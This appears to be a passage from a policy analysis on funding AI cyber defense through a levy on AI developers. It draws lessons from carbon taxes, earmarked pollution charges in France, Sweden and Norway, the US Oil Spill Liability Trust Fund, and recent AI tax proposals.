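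Suppose that with the right carbon tax in place, a car company would earn $90 million from a better gasoline engine and $70 million from a better battery. The battery research would also be worth $50 million to later inventors, who would pay the company nothing for it. The battery would be better for society, but the company would choose the engine. A research subsidy of slightly more than $20 million would make the battery more profitable. Raising the carbon tax far enough would do the same, but drivers would then pay too much.

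Car makers do seem to respond this way. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* used patents from 80 countries and found that companies facing higher fuel prices (including tax) develop clean technology more and dirty technology less. Companies also tend to continue with whichever kind they have worked on before.

Defensive AI research is similar in one respect. A reliable method for automatically checking that a patch is safe would help every software maintainer, but its inventor would probably collect only a small part of the benefit, and a charge on harmful models would not correct that.

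In the climate model, a better battery doesn't improve gasoline engines. But research on finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so subsidizing it advances both sides' technology. The climate analogy works best for research that attackers can't easily use, such as testing patches or rewriting old software in programming languages that prevent whole classes of mistakes.

The climate subsidies can also be temporary if clean technology is a good enough substitute for dirty technology. Once clean technology is ahead, researchers and customers prefer it even without a subsidy. But attackers will not switch to defense when it improves. They will look for ways around it, so public support for defensive research would probably have to continue for as long as they do.

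### What happened when levies paid for cleanup?

Some governments have earmarked the revenue from a pollution charge for reducing the same pollution. From 1990, France taxed large plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. It spent about three quarters of the money on subsidies for cleanup equipment and related studies. The subsidies covered 15 percent of the cost of standard equipment and up to 35 percent for very innovative equipment, with a bonus for smaller companies. Nearly every applicant received a subsidy.

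Millock and Nauges, in *Ex Post Evaluation of an Earmarked Tax on Air Pollution*, studied 226 plants between 1990 and 1998, of which 62 received a subsidy. They estimated how the tax and the subsidy each changed a plant's emissions, in tons:

| Sector | Nitrogen oxides: tax | Nitrogen oxides: subsidy | Sulfur dioxide: tax | Sulfur dioxide: subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | −808 | +4,566 | −1,486 | +10,937 |
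| Coke | −857 | +2,070 | −2,019 | +5,787 |
| Chemicals | −578 | +2,660 | −957 | +5,587 |

In every sector, the tax reduced emissions, but the subsidy increased them by more. Millock and Nauges attribute this to the low tax rate and to subsidized equipment that didn't work very well. The tax was €23 to €38 a ton, while one estimate put the cost of preventing a ton of sulfur dioxide at €309 to €986. The subsidy also made cleanup cheaper, so plants burned more fuel.

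These figures are hard to believe. The plants that received subsidies emitted an average of 868 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so a subsidy for 15 percent of a filter's cost can hardly have added thousands of tons. The study predicted which plants would install equipment partly from how much tax they paid, and plants that pollute more pay more tax. Some of the apparent effect of the subsidy may therefore just reflect that these plants polluted more anyway. The models also explain only 11 to 16 percent of the variation in emissions. The French case is a good example of a tax set too low to change much, but it is weak evidence that the subsidies made pollution worse.

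Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, introduced in 1992, was more than a hundred times the French rate per ton. The government returns nearly all the money to the plants that pay it, in proportion to the energy they produce. If the average plant emits 200 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, a plant that emits 300 pays a net 4,000 kronor for each gigawatt-hour, and a plant that emits 100 receives 4,000.

*Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) reports that NOx emissions per unit of energy fell by half between 1992 and 2007. About a third of the reductions in the first five years cost little or nothing, because plants had to monitor their emissions continuously and could see how to tune their furnaces. Total emissions stayed roughly flat, as energy production rose by 77 percent and the government extended the charge to smaller plants.

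The drawback is that the average plant pays nothing overall for the pollution that remains. In the factory example, a $5 tax refunded this way would lead to a price of $11.20 and emissions of 35.2 tons, exactly the same as the legal limit. The system also needs many participants, because a company gets back part of whatever it pays:

incentive to cut a ton = charge × (1 − company's share of output)

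In Sweden, no owner ever had more than 12 percent of output. An AI developer with 40 percent of the market would have only 60 percent of the right incentive.

Norway's fund, which began in 2008, pays companies for verified cuts in emissions instead of for output. *Refunded emission payments scheme* (Heimvik, 2020) shows that, in theory, this can meet a target at the lowest cost with a much smaller charge than a tax alone would need. Suppose it would take a tax of $10 a ton to cut emissions from 100 tons to 70. A charge of $3 a ton plus a reward of $7 for each ton avoided has the same effect, because a company still gains $10 by avoiding a ton. The $210 the fund collects covers the rewards exactly. But someone has to know that emissions would otherwise have been 100 tons. Companies can exploit such a baseline, as the refrigerant factories did, and for AI misuse the baseline would be a guess.

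### What can AI policy learn from the oil spill fund?

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a closer analogy for cyber risk, since oil spills are also rare and occasionally enormous. Oil companies paid a few cents a barrel into the fund, which pays for emergency cleanup and compensates victims, then tries to recover the money from whoever caused the spill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) reports that the fund's balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024. The fund earned $362 million in interest in 2024, more than its recent annual spending.

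That balance would still not cover a disaster. The fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill, while the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP and other companies about $67 billion. The limit didn't matter then because those companies paid directly, but it would have mattered if the spill had been caused by a company too small to pay.

The tax was the same per barrel on a well-run tanker as on a rusty one, so it gave nobody a reason to be careful. That incentive has to come from liability. A cyber fund could get money to a hospital within days of an attack, but there would rarely be anyone to bill afterward. If hospitals could count on the money, some would also spend less on defense.

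The oil tax has gaps too. It doesn't cover crude from oil sands, although the fund pays to clean up spills of it. A cyber fund would probably have the same problem with open-weight models. Congress has also let the tax lapse several times. The latest rate, 9 cents a barrel, expired on December 31, 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026).

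### Should the revenue decide how much to spend?

The right charge would raise the right amount for subsidies only by coincidence, because the charge depends on how much harm another unit of AI use does, while the subsidy depends on how many worthwhile defenses people aren't buying. In the best combination for toxic waste, the output tax raises $642,900 and the subsidy costs only $193,000. In Martín-Herrán and Rubio's numerical example, by contrast, both versions of the policy run a deficit.

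Revenue from the charge and the amount worth spending on defense can also diverge. Suppose the charge raises $300 million a year and worthwhile defender subsidies cost $300 million. If attackers then move half of their activity to open-weight models, the correct charge on the harm it still covers might raise only $150 million, although clinics face as many attacks as before. A government that can spend only the revenue would have to halve the subsidies. If instead a new defense makes most attacks fail, an earmarked fund can keep growing with little left to spend it on, as the oil spill fund did.

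Earmarking can still be worth it for political reasons. Millock and Nauges think it may be necessary to overcome industry's resistance to a tax. A compromise would be to guarantee defenders a fixed budget, paid from the levy first and from general taxes if the levy falls short. Any surplus from the levy would go to the treasury.

### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

Many proposals would tax AI, but their sponsors usually want to fund something other than cyber defense. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) lists options from data center water fees to a tax on layoffs. None is called a cyber defense levy, though several could fund cyber defense.

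The main concern in Congress is jobs. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed fund would tax technology companies to help with job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden would use some of the revenue from a new excise tax to help workers displaced by AI, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on their data centers' energy use and invest the money in workers. OpenAI has suggested taxes related to automated labor to pay for social programs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

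Public money for cyber defense is arriving separately. In October 2026, Britain announced £130 million for AI cyber defense as part of a larger AI package (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*).

A legislature could easily redirect the revenue from one of the proposed taxes to hospitals and water utilities, but the choice of tax would matter. A tax on profits might raise nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Ramzanali notes are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on tokens or revenue would raise money immediately, but at a flat rate it would work like the tax on oil barrels, which paid for cleanup without making anyone more careful. To raise money and also make developers more careful, the law would need to reduce the tax for those whose safeguards pass regular outside tests.

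Some of the money could also return to the companies that paid it. Suppose developers pay $1 billion, and hospitals spend $600 million of it on those developers' security tools, which cost $200 million to provide. The developers make a $400 million profit on the tools, so the levy's net cost to them is $600 million. That profit is a fair reward only if the hospitals were free to spend the money on something else.
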